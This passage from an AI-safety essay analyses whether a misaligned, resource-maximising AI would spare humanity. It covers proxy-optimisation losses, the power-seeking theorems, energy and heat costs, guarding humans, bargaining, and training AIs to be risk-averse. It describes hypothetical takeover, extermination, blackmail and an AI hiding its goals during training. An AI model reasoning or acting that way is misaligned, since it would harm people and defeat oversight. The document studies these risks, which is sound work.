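Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which all compete for limited space and attention. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, the total value of all four rises at first, then levels off and falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the goal, and each eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

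However, driving an attribute to its minimum doesn't always reduce total value. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example with only two attributes, happiness and beauty, where value is their sum and neither can fall below zero. An agent whose goal mentions only happiness pushes the world to a happiness of about 4.25 and a beauty of 0. The world's value falls from 6 to 4.25 if it began with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each.

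Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the losses have no limit. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must either require more resources than are available or make the world bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Neth objects that these conditions are too weak, because they don't guarantee a loss where the minimum is fairly high, as in his example, and too strong, because they exclude any measure of value that limits how bad things can get.

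He proposes a simpler condition, that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every achievable world in which it falls to the minimum is worse than today's. The means of survival surely meet this condition for most people. If an AI's goal omitted the food supply and the minimum were famine, hardly anyone would accept famine in exchange for more of something else. This conclusion doesn't require the extra condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use for unlimited losses.

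They also describe two ways to avoid the loss. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its score is also a gain for people. Or people could revise the goal at regular intervals, as long as the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for them to react, and doesn't stop the revisions. Neth points out that both methods require someone to track attributes that may be hard to measure, which is often why the goal omitted them.

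The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, was mostly positive but recorded doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. Those doubts are reasonable, since few real systems pursue a fixed goal long enough to reach the best possible state. The proof also doesn't determine how long this would take, so people might have plenty of time to notice the damage and intervene.

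### Thorstad's criticisms

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that models like the regional one do little to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. He finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but not especially novel, and compares it to his own indifference to the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds to powder every morning. But the argument he criticises is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including ones that care about people.

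Theorem 2 is unsurprising, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say themselves, but it answers people like Tipler, who had denied its conclusion. Theorem 3 covers agents that care about people, up to a point. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes moves resources between regions is not alarming, because most people think this is sometimes right. He is correct that the theorem doesn't establish the alarming claim, which is that an agent would take enough to disempower humanity permanently. In the Bit Universe the agent takes everything, but that world has only one kind of resource and the agent values the last 1 in a region as much as the first.

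He also objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low weight on the human region. He assumes that human designers would set the weight, and he thinks it would be a simple matter for them to make it large. Resources would then flow into the human region from everywhere else. (Thorstad's version of the Bit Universe allows the agent to burn only 1s. With four human 1s and four 0s elsewhere, this would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 1, but his objection would be the same.)

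The theorems hold whatever the weight is, so they can't show that it will be low. But a large weight is not enough. The agent with a weight of 2 overwrote the pattern that the humans wanted, so the designers would also have to specify the right state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what can happen when designers leave something out of that specification, but not how likely they are to leave out anything vital. Developers of current AI systems also don't set a weight directly. They train a system and then try to find out what it values, so how easily they can get a large weight on the right state depends on how training works.

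Thorstad then lists changes that would make an agent less willing to sacrifice one region for another. The agent could have bounded utility, be averse to risk, or follow moral rules that forbid some acts even when they would increase the total.

Bounding the agent's total utility would not change its choice in the regional model. The agent would still prefer a total of 4 to a total of 3, even if both numbers were rescaled to stay below a fixed limit without changing their order. Risk aversion wouldn't change the choice either, because the agent knows the outcome of every action. Outside the model, both could matter if, for example, an attempt to take humans' resources might fail and leave the agent with nothing.

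A limit on what the other region can contribute works better. Suppose the first 1 there is worth 1, the second a half, the third a quarter and the fourth an eighth. Burning all four human bits then raises the region's value only from 1.5 to 1.875. The agent spares all four at any weight above 0.125, compared with 0.5 before. But if the weight is zero, it still burns them all, because 1.875 is more than 1.5. Bounded utility of this kind reduces how much concern is required, but some is still necessary.

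A moral rule against taking anything from the human region would protect humans even from an agent that didn't value that region. The theorems wouldn't apply to such an agent because it would no longer choose from all physically possible strategies. This is consistent with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's conclusion that developers should either avoid building powerful agents that maximise a utility function or give them a goal that treats humans well. People still disagree about how difficult either would be, and the model has no bearing on that.

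Thorstad also suggests that the agent could estimate the probability that humans would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability or by its square. In the case with four human bits of weight 0, burning them is worth 4 and sparing them is worth 2. If humans would certainly accept being spared, the agent burns their bits only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that they would accept that too. Squaring the probability raises the threshold to about 71%. With a million 0s in the other region, burning is worth 500,002 and sparing is worth 500,000, so even without squaring, the agent would have to be more than 99.999% sure that humans would accept the burning.

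The penalty is therefore most effective when humans hold only a small part of what the agent could use, which is the situation Tipler had in mind. But it depends on how humans would judge a plan, so a plan that harmed them in a way they failed to recognise would escape the penalty. An agent that searched for the highest-scoring plan might well find one like this.

The debate has since moved to more general models. Some had doubted the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, and Tarsney (2025) set out to formalise it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He concludes that the claim contains some truth but may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. He thinks it is more predictive for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad remained unconvinced, arguing in 2026 that none of the leading defences of the claim is strong enough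 to support fears of disempowerment.

Tarsney's exception matters for the regional model because the agent in that model has nearly absolute power from the start. Humans appear only as part of a region's state, and the agent can predict how they will respond to anything it does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that analysing several similarly powerful agents competing for the same resources would require a different model.

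## The case from abundance, and what sparing humans would cost

Tipler (2015), the physicist whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to refute, expected humans and AI systems to want different places. Humans can live only in a thin layer of air around one small planet, he wrote in *AI's Will Save Us All*, whereas AI systems would have the whole universe to expand into. He predicted that they would "leave the Earth, and never look back", compared the Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated, and asked whether anyone wants to go back there.

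Tipler's comparison with the Rift Valley works against him, because millions of people still live there. Humans spread across the world without giving up the place they started from, and machines could do the same. Tipler also thought AI systems might take the Moon and Mars apart. If Mars is worth taking apart, an AI would need some reason to treat the Earth differently. His reason is that AI systems would share the non-violent attitude on which science depends, but an AI could block a planet's sunlight without being violent.

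Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has made a similar prediction for years. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said AI systems would realise that "most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere" but in space. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said they would want those resources to build more robots, bigger AI systems and factories that copy themselves. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he gave this expansion into space as a reason not to worry. He gave the consulting firm BCG another reason, that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves.

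If he is right, AI systems would mostly ignore humans, but that would not protect humans from the side effects of a large project. TelecomTV's report, for example, notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth and the rest escapes, then quotes Schmidhuber: "It's not going to stay like that." Machines that caught the rest from inside the Earth's orbit would also catch the light that now reaches the Earth, unless they left a gap.

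Yudkowsky used the billionaire's $77 to answer a shorter version of the argument, which he attributes to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. His essay, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished, replied to a Twitter post. He says the post's author didn't believe developers could make an AI care about humanity, and so relied only on the size of the solar system.

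In *The Limits to AIs*, the chemist Ugo Bardi makes an ecological version of this argument. He starts from a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of single-celled animals in one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Species with the same needs can often coexist if they live in different places, though, and Bardi expects a boundary between humans and machines like the treeline between forest and grass. Humans and machines compete for land now, but he thinks machines will find much better sources of energy in space and may leave most of the Earth to us.

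Trees don't displace grass above the treeline because they can't grow there. Machines work well on Earth, so a similar boundary between machines and humans would last only if machines did so much better in space that using Earth was never worthwhile.

### When the Earth would be worth the trouble

For the first machines, space might well be better than Earth. A solar panel in space near the Earth can face the Sun day and night, and it receives about 1,360 watts per square metre. A square metre of land receives an average of about 116 watts, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares's rough figure. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, but a panel that weighed a kilogram per square metre and turned a fifth of the light into electricity would generate that much in about three days. Real rockets use many times the minimum, but the panel would still soon generate more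 energy than its launch used. An AI that had only one panel and could launch it cheaply should therefore put it in orbit.

The best version of the abundance argument is that every later panel would also have a better site than a wheat field, so the effort of clearing the field would always achieve more elsewhere. This gives even an AI that doesn't care about the farmer a reason not to take the Earth.

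However, this reason to spare the Earth lasts only until the better sites run out. Going from the world's present energy use to the whole output of the Sun takes about 45 doublings. If energy use doubled every 30 years, which is a little over 2% growth a year, that would take about 1,350 years. If it doubled every year, as it might with factories that copy themselves, it would take 45 years, so even if an AI used the Earth last, it could do so within a human lifetime. The next star is more than four light years away, and an AI would have to wait years for anything it sent there to be of use, which would make wheat fields on Earth more attractive by comparison.

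Humans would also be safe if taking the Earth always used more resources than it yielded. This is implausible for fields, since solar panels on the ground generate as much energy as went into making them within a few years. It is less clearly implausible for the planet's matter, because an AI would have to lift all of it out of the Earth's own gravity. That would take about 2 × 10³² joules, far beyond anything humans could manage, but the Sun gives off that much in about a week, and an AI with a complete Dyson swarm could capture it.

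The early period is a bigger problem for the abundance argument, because the first mines and factories would be on Earth. Humans know that asteroids are full of metal but still mine it in Australia because that is cheaper. An AI would be much better than humans at spaceflight, but it would also be better at mining. *On Eating the Sun* argues that the Earth probably contains more than enough energy for the computing needed to work out how to take the Sun apart. If so, an AI in a hurry would want the Earth most before it could use anything else. Bardi may be right that competition for land is temporary, but humans would still have to survive that period.

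Fusing all the heavy hydrogen in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day. The optimists are therefore right that an AI with an unlimited goal would eventually have to leave the Earth, but they have less reason to think that the planet would still be livable afterward.

So the abundance argument also needs a reason for the AI to spare the Earth. Some of its supporters suggest curiosity, since the living world is the result of billions of years of evolution and may be unique. But the AI's curiosity might run out, or samples and scans might satisfy it. Even a weak reason could be enough, though, if sparing humans means giving up few resources, and that amount can be estimated.

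### The price of sunlight and food

Light from the Sun spreads out evenly in all directions. At the Earth's distance d, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius r, catches the light that falls on a disc with an area of πr². Its share of the Sun's light is therefore:

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

With r = 6.4 million metres and d = 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is Yudkowsky's figure for the fraction of the Sun's output that a Dyson swarm would give up by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight.

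The gap would have to let through much more light than that. The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, so the light that reaches us comes from a broad disc and narrows on the way. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across for people on Earth to see the whole Sun. About 14 parts in a million of the Sun's light would pass through it, and nearly all of this would miss the Earth. Collectors at that distance would also orbit faster than the Earth, so they would have to steer around the gap or leave open a whole ring, which would let through about 0.7% of the Sun's light.

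An AI could catch the light that missed the Earth with more collectors farther out, which would bring the share of sunlight it gives up back down to about Yudkowsky's figure. It could also close the gap and light the Earth with lamps. If the lamps turned half of their power into light, they would use about one part in a billion of the Sun's output.

People could survive on much less. The table compares four amounts of energy with the total available to an AI that has only the Sun and to one that has all the starlight in the reachable universe. Both totals are Ord's.

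| What the AI leaves | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output | Share of starlight in the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy of 8 billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Sunlight to grow that food at 1% efficiency | 8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻³³ |
| Sunlight on today's cropland | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻³² |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ |

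Nobody could live on the amount in the first row alone, because food also has to be grown. Today's cropland covers roughly 15 million square kilometres and receives about 20 times the amount of light in the second row. Most crops are less than 1% efficient, and much of the harvest is fed to animals or wasted.

An AI that spared the Earth would give up a larger share of the solar system's matter than of its sunlight. The Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, which is several thousand times its share of the sunlight. If the AI couldn't take stars apart and had to build with the rock and metal of the four inner planets, the Earth would be about half of its supply. Leaving the planet whole would then be a serious sacrifice, at least until the AI reached other stars.

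An AI would give up comparatively little energy by leaving forests and animals alone. Burning every living thing on land would yield about 1.5 × 10²² joules, based on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure for living matter. The Sun gives off that much in 40 millionths of a second. Still, that energy would meet the world's present needs for about 40 years, so a young AI on Earth might want it.

### Heat and delay

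An AI could leave humans their sunlight and their forests and still make the Earth unlivable. Almost all the energy that factories and computers use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If machines add heat equal to a fraction x of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, its average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvins (15°C), rises to roughly:

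T = 288 × (1 + x)^¼

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and humans use about a ten-thousandth as much, so their waste heat warms the planet by less than a hundredth of a degree. (Greenhouse gases are a separate and much larger problem.) Using a hundred times as much energy would warm it by 0.7°C, a thousand times as much by 7°C, and ten thousand times as much by 54°C, which hardly anyone could survive outdoors. These estimates ignore feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would probably add to the warming.

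Exponential growth would leave little time between the first warning and disaster. If energy use on Earth doubled every year, waste heat would go from negligible to lethal in about 13 years, and warming would go from 7°C to 54°C in a little over three years. Solar panels on the ground would take up land, but they would add less heat because most of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Mines and chemical plants could poison the air and water long before waste heat mattered.

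An AI could avoid all this by limiting its industry on Earth and growing in space instead, but the limit might slow it down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that factories double in number every month on Earth and every two months in space. An AI that didn't care about the heat might keep growing on Earth until its machines gave off as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun. One that stopped at 1% of that would have to make between six and seven of its doublings in space, each taking a month longer, so it would finish its Dyson swarm about seven months later. The delay depends mainly on how much slower growth is in space, and it would almost disappear if growth were just as fast there.

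Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by more like a month than a year. He added that people who expect AI to advance as explosively as Yudkowsky and Soares do should probably expect a delay of only hours or days. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

Even a short delay can cost an AI far more than the Earth's sunlight, because it postpones everything else the AI will ever do. Ord's figures give a price. The reachable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is:

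3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, which gives the following prices.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | one part in 1.8 trillion |
| 1 month | one part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | one part in 5 billion |
| 5 years | one part in a billion |

An AI that delays by a month loses about a quarter of a galaxy, with more than 10 billion stars. This is a tiny share of everything the AI could reach, but it is still about 4 × 10¹⁸ times as much as it would lose by leaving the Earth all its sunlight for good, and an indifferent AI would not accept that loss.

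The estimate doesn't depend much on the details. An Effective Altruism Forum entry on wasted cosmic resources, edited by Pablo, cites an earlier argument by Christiano that because the universe is about 10 billion years old, we should not expect a single year to destroy much more than one part in 10 billion of its value. Astronomical observations seem to support this. An AI that cared about starlight going unused, as well as about galaxies drifting out of reach, would lose about one part in 4 billion a year. Ord found that the proportion lost is nearly the same for ships travelling at any speed from 2% of the speed of light up. Even an AI that could never leave the solar system would lose a similar proportion, about one part in 5 billion for a year's delay, since the Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years.

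An AI might have its own reasons to wait. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made a civilisation's spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or improved its chance of ever launching them by the same amount. An AI might easily spend a month checking its designs to achieve a larger gain than that. But it could do this while its factories heated the Earth, so its willingness to wait wouldn't be enough to save humans.

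### The price of guarding humans

An AI that let humans live might also want to stop them from building a rival. Suppose it assigned each person ten guards, each an AI system running on a kilowatt. The 80 billion guards would use 8 × 10¹³ watts, which is two parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output and about as much as the sunlight needed to grow everyone's food at 1% efficiency.

This assumes that the guards succeed. One commenter on Soares's essay doubted that they always would, because humans might survive for an immense time and somebody might eventually build an AI without the guards noticing. He didn't think such a rival was likely to win, but he thought the AI might lose far more from even a small threat than from killing everyone.

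His worry is reasonable, because a rival would threaten everything the AI has, whereas the guards use little energy. For an AI that values every galaxy equally, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the reachable universe is as bad as five years of delay. Christiano, who expected controlling humans to take very few resources, thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion. Nobody has shown that this is possible, but a rival starting with whatever the guards overlooked would be at an enormous disadvantage.

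### Published estimates

Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion of its resources by killing humans. At Ord's rate, that range corresponds to a delay of two days to five years. His guess of about a month for the delay is well within that range, at one part in 60 billion.

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research rank three ways of sparing people by price:

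- Preserving the Earth is the most expensive. He thinks it would probably cost less than one part in a billion.
- Keeping people alive in shelters while industry boils the oceans and destroys the living world would cost less. He gives no separate figure for this.
- Keeping people only as emulations, computer copies of their minds, might cost around one part in a trillion, or even less.

At Ord's rate, an AI could wait nearly five years for the Earth's sake before losing one part in a billion, the first of these figures. The figure for emulations corresponds to a wait of about two days. An emulation needs no air, food or mild climate, so the AI would only have to wait until it had scanned everyone's brain. Greenblatt counts this as survival for people who consent to it or would accept it on reflection, and as death for everyone else.

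Shelters might be more expensive than they sound. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, posted on LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, argued that air, food and a safe environment are cheap only because the Earth supplies them. In an economy that was taking the Earth apart, they would be complicated products that had to be made. An AI that would pay a dollar for your survival might not pay for these products.

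Suppose that each person in a shelter needs 20 kilowatts to power lamps for growing food and another 10 to maintain the air, water and temperature. Eight billion people would then need 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is only six parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output, so an AI with a finished Dyson swarm could easily supply it. But it is more than ten times the world's present energy use, so an AI that ruined the Earth early on might have to devote much of its power to shelters or let people die. The shelters would still take only a tiny share of the AI's energy over the long run, so a patient AI that cared at all about people could plan ahead and keep the Earth livable until the shelters were ready.

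### What could raise the price

All the low figures depend on the assumption that a galaxy the AI reaches in a billion years is worth as much to it as one it could have today. An impatient AI might instead value everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, an unremarkable rate for a human investor. A month's delay would then reduce the total value it hoped to gain by about 0.4%, more than 200 million times the loss at Ord's rate. It would also place almost no value on distant galaxies, so the Earth and its neighbourhood would make up a much larger part of what it wanted.

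Much milder impatience would matter too. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt writes that an extremely small wish to keep humans alive might not be enough if a month's delay reduced the value the AI could get by much more than one part in a million. A month's delay would cause a loss of one part in a million if the AI discounted the future by only about 0.0012% a year. He adds that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a takeover, especially a slow one, and would be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

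A patient AI could also lose a lot by delaying if it had rivals. A month's delay would reduce the resources available to the whole machine economy by only one part in 60 billion, but a single competitor could lose a large part of its share if the others used that month to claim what it had left unclaimed.

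## The case from diminishing returns and goals that can be satisfied

An AI that left the Earth its sunlight would give up less than one part in 2 billion of the Sun's output. How much that loss matters to the AI depends on its goal. A paperclip maximiser gets as much from the last watt as from the first, but most human wants have diminishing returns. Few people would bet their only home on a coin toss to win a hundred more. An AI with similar wants might gain very little by taking the resources humans use, and it could lose a lot by trying.

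### Four goals

Let R be the share of all obtainable resources that an AI holds, from 0 to 1, and let k be the share at which it starts to have enough. The value V that the AI gets from its share could take any of these forms:

- Linear: V = R
- Logarithmic: V = ln(1 + R/k)
- Bounded: V = 1 − e^(−R/k)
- Satiable: V = 1 if R is at least k, and 0 otherwise

Under the logarithmic goal, once the AI holds much more than k, each doubling of its share adds about the same value. Under the bounded goal, value can't exceed 1, and each additional k of resources closes 63% of the remaining gap. The table sets k at 1% and gives the value of three shares as a percentage of the value of holding everything.

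| Share held | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded | Satiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 63% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | almost 100% | 100% |

The 1% figure is arbitrary and doesn't describe a modest AI, since 1% of the Sun's output is about 200 billion times the power humans use today.

### Taking the Earth last

Suppose an AI already has all the Sun's output except the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ that reaches the Earth, and it is considering whether to take that too. The linear AI would gain 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the value of holding everything. For the bounded AI, the value of a little more is the slope of the curve times the amount:

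(1/k) × e^(−R/k) × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 100 × e^(−100) × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵¹

This number is extremely small but above zero, so an indifferent AI with nothing to deter it would still take the sunlight. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't protect humans. The satiable AI would neither gain nor lose by taking the sunlight.

With diminishing returns, a tiny opposing reason can be enough to stop an AI from taking the Earth. If taking it carried some chance of the AI losing everything in a disaster, the linear AI would hold back only if that chance were above about one in 2 billion, while the bounded AI would hold back at a chance of one in 10⁵⁰. A regard for humans too slight for any test to detect would also be enough to make the bounded AI hold back.

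A tiny reason could also lead the bounded AI to act against humans. If humans had one chance in 10⁴⁰ of ever destroying what the AI holds, it would gain billions of times more from removing that danger than from taking the sunlight.

The logarithmic AI is much closer to the linear one than to the bounded one. It would gain about 10⁻¹⁰ of the value of holding everything, roughly a fifth of what the linear AI would gain. So it matters how fast an AI's returns diminish, not just whether they do.

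These figures also assume that the AI already has plenty of resources. An AI with almost nothing is on the steep part of its curve, where each unit of resources is worth 100 times as much under the bounded goal as under the linear one. The Earth's sunlight would then be worth 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ to the bounded AI, so it might want the Earth badly at the start of its expansion, though it would gain very little from it by the end.

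### A sure share against a gamble

Diminishing returns have a larger effect when the AI has to risk something. Suppose humans offer an AI a guaranteed 5% of all resources. The AI can accept, or it can try to seize everything, with a probability p of success. If it fails, humans shut it down and it gets nothing. It does better by trying if:

p × V(1) > V(0.05)

The table gives the chance of success above which each AI would refuse the 5% and gamble. It also gives the guaranteed share that each AI would value as much as a 50% or 90% chance of everything.

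| Goal | Refuses 5% if its chance is above | Share worth a 50% chance | Share worth a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Logarithmic | 39% | 9% | 63% |
| Bounded | 99.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Satiable | never | 1% | 1% |

This seems a much better argument for peace than the one about sunlight, in which the AI had to give something up and got nothing back. Here the AI gets safety in return, so even an AI that is completely indifferent to humans could accept.

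Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one insatiable goal among thousands would keep an AI wanting more. This defeats the argument about sunlight, but not the argument that an AI would accept a 5% share rather than gamble on seizing everything. Suppose that 99.9% of what an AI could gain from holding everything comes from the bounded goal and 0.1% from a linear one. Taking the Earth's sunlight would now gain it 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ rather than 10⁻⁵¹, which is enough to make it want the sunlight. But it would still accept the 5% unless its chance of seizing everything were above 99.2%.

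However, the AI has to believe that the attempt might fail. Humans can't offer this bargain to an AI that has already won or is almost certain to win. The AI must also believe the offer. If the bounded AI thought there was only a 50% chance that humans would keep their promise, it would make the attempt if it thought its chance of success was above about 50%.

We can predict very little from the fact that an AI's goal is bounded unless we also know how much it takes to get near the bound. If k were ten times all the resources the AI could ever get, the bounded curve would be almost straight over the range the AI could reach. That AI would refuse the 5% at any chance of success above 5.2%, much like the linear AI.

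### If humans want little

Peace is also easier to reach if a small share would nearly satisfy humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, Shulman and Bostrom think it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because total resources would be so large.

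One ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, divided among 8 billion people, would give each person about 5 trillion watts, roughly a quarter of the power the whole world uses now. One ten-thousandth of the reachable universe contains about 2 million galaxies.

Shulman and Bostrom were writing about what would be morally acceptable, but the arithmetic also works for a linear AI that cares only about paperclips. If it would win a war for everything with probability p, it would accept any settlement that left humans a share smaller than 1 − p. For example, if humans had a one in a thousand chance of stopping it, it would do better to let them have 0.01% than to fight. Humans would do better to take the 0.01% unless their chance of winning were above 90%. Both sides would therefore gain from this deal if humans' chance of winning were between 0.01% and 90%, even though the AI's goal is unlimited.

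But if humans' chance of stopping the AI were below one in 10,000, a linear AI would no longer give up 0.01% to avoid a war. It might still leave them the Earth's sunlight if that chance were above about one in 2 billion.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has an example with a similar structure, about bargaining between groups with different moral views. Most people might want a future that is wonderful by common-sense standards, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, each group would get nearly the best future it could imagine.

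### If both sides want everything

If humans also have a linear goal, such as filling as many galaxies as possible with happy people, they would accept a share only if it were at least 1 − p, and the AI would concede no more than 1 − p. The only split both would accept gives humans exactly 1 − p, and neither side gains by settling there because each galaxy is worth as much to one side as to the other.

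War usually destroys things, so a deal can leave both sides better off. If a war at even odds would destroy a tenth of everything, each side could expect to end up with 45% on average by fighting, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than that. But they would still disagree over how to divide the remaining tenth, and each would have reason to hold out for all of it.

Two sides with linear goals can gain more from compromise if they want different things. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* imagines a conflict between people who want to end the suffering of wild animals and deep ecologists who want to preserve nature. A fight at even odds has an expected value of 50 for each side. They could instead agree to remove the animals the ecologists care about least and keep some of everything for diversity, which might guarantee each side a value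 of 60.

Forethought doubts that such gains would be large when both sides' goals are linear and very specific. If each side's favourite use of a galaxy is a precise arrangement of matter, a hybrid is unlikely to be worth much to either. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser, for example, would be unlikely to gain much from one. Similarly, two groups that both value worship but disagree about the deity may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

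So it matters a great deal whether humans would be content with a small share. A small share would almost certainly be enough for food, shelter and comfort. But Forethought argues that as people become millions of times richer, they will spend more and more on the wants whose returns diminish most slowly. These need not be altruistic, since someone might want to collect galaxies or have more shrines to himself than a rival has. Forethought also notes that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return, which weakly suggests that getting richer doesn't by itself shift people's spending towards altruism.

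The timing of a bargain could therefore affect whether it satisfies both sides. People who negotiated today might get most of what they want from a small share. If they waited until they were very rich, their remaining wants might be linear, and no small share would satisfy them. Forethought makes this point about bargains among people. It seems to apply at least as well to a bargain with an AI, whose chance of winning a war would probably also be growing.

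Forethought also worries about threats, because a party that cares about something can lose resources to anyone who credibly threatens to damage it. Humans who wanted only the Earth would be easy to satisfy, but an AI could blackmail them by demanding everything else in exchange for leaving the Earth alone.

### Training an AI to avoid gambles

Nobody knows whether AI systems will turn out to have goals that have diminishing returns or can be satisfied. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that AI companies train their systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that an AI would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the training otherwise goes wrong and the AI ends up wanting paperclips, developers can pay it not to rebel, provided it is risk-averse.

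The function they recommend is the bounded one, applied to wealth in dollars:

V = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here k is $100 rather than 1% of all resources. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping their promise if it cooperates. The payment w that makes it indifferent satisfies:

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01w)) = 0.5

The answer is just over $393, which Thornley and MacAskill round up to $394. At an annual discount rate of 10%, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. A linear AI with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill point out that humans could hardly make a believable promise of that size.

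They prefer this curve partly because it keeps the AI from taking bigger risks as it gets richer. If the AI turns down a gamble when it has $10, it also turns it down when it has $1 million. An AI with the logarithmic goal would become more willing to stake a given sum as its wealth grew, so paying it regular wages might slowly make it more dangerous.

Developers wouldn't have to get the curve exactly right. If k were $1 million, the AI would behave almost like a linear one in gambles of around $1,000, but about $3.94 million would still buy its cooperation in the example above. That could be affordable for a very capable worker. But if the curve made the AI too cautious, it would rather steal $10 with 99% certainty than wait for a likely but less certain $394.

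Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI's preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe would be odd but consistent. Nobody could exploit the AI by offering it a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain, so even a clever AI would have no obvious reason to give up the preference.

A more serious problem arises if the AI values only human welfare and is risk-averse about that rather than about its own wealth. It would give great weight to avoiding the very worst futures, and Thornley and MacAskill say it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. They therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare. They think it fits better with a goal of following instructions within limits.

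### Whether caution would carry over

Developers can train an AI on real gambles over a few dollars but not on real chances to take over the world, so the proposal depends on caution learned from small gambles carrying over to enormous ones.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then tested whether it stayed cautious when the stakes were astronomically high. According to Thornley, who worked on the study, and MacAskill, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.

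This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about takeovers. Nobody can offer a model the universe, so its choices at those stakes are hypothetical. A small model also has no plans that a real takeover would serve. An AI that already had an ambitious goal and understood its training might choose the cautious option every time to hide that goal, and Thornley and MacAskill accept that their method would fail on such an AI. They hope an AI can learn risk aversion before it is capable of such deception, which may be possible because risk aversion seems quick to teach.

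Even if the training worked, an AI that was certain of victory would rebel. Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker systems will probably come first, and that deals with these systems could help humans prepare. For example, humans could pay an AI to reveal that it has the wrong goals, or to do research on making its successors safe.

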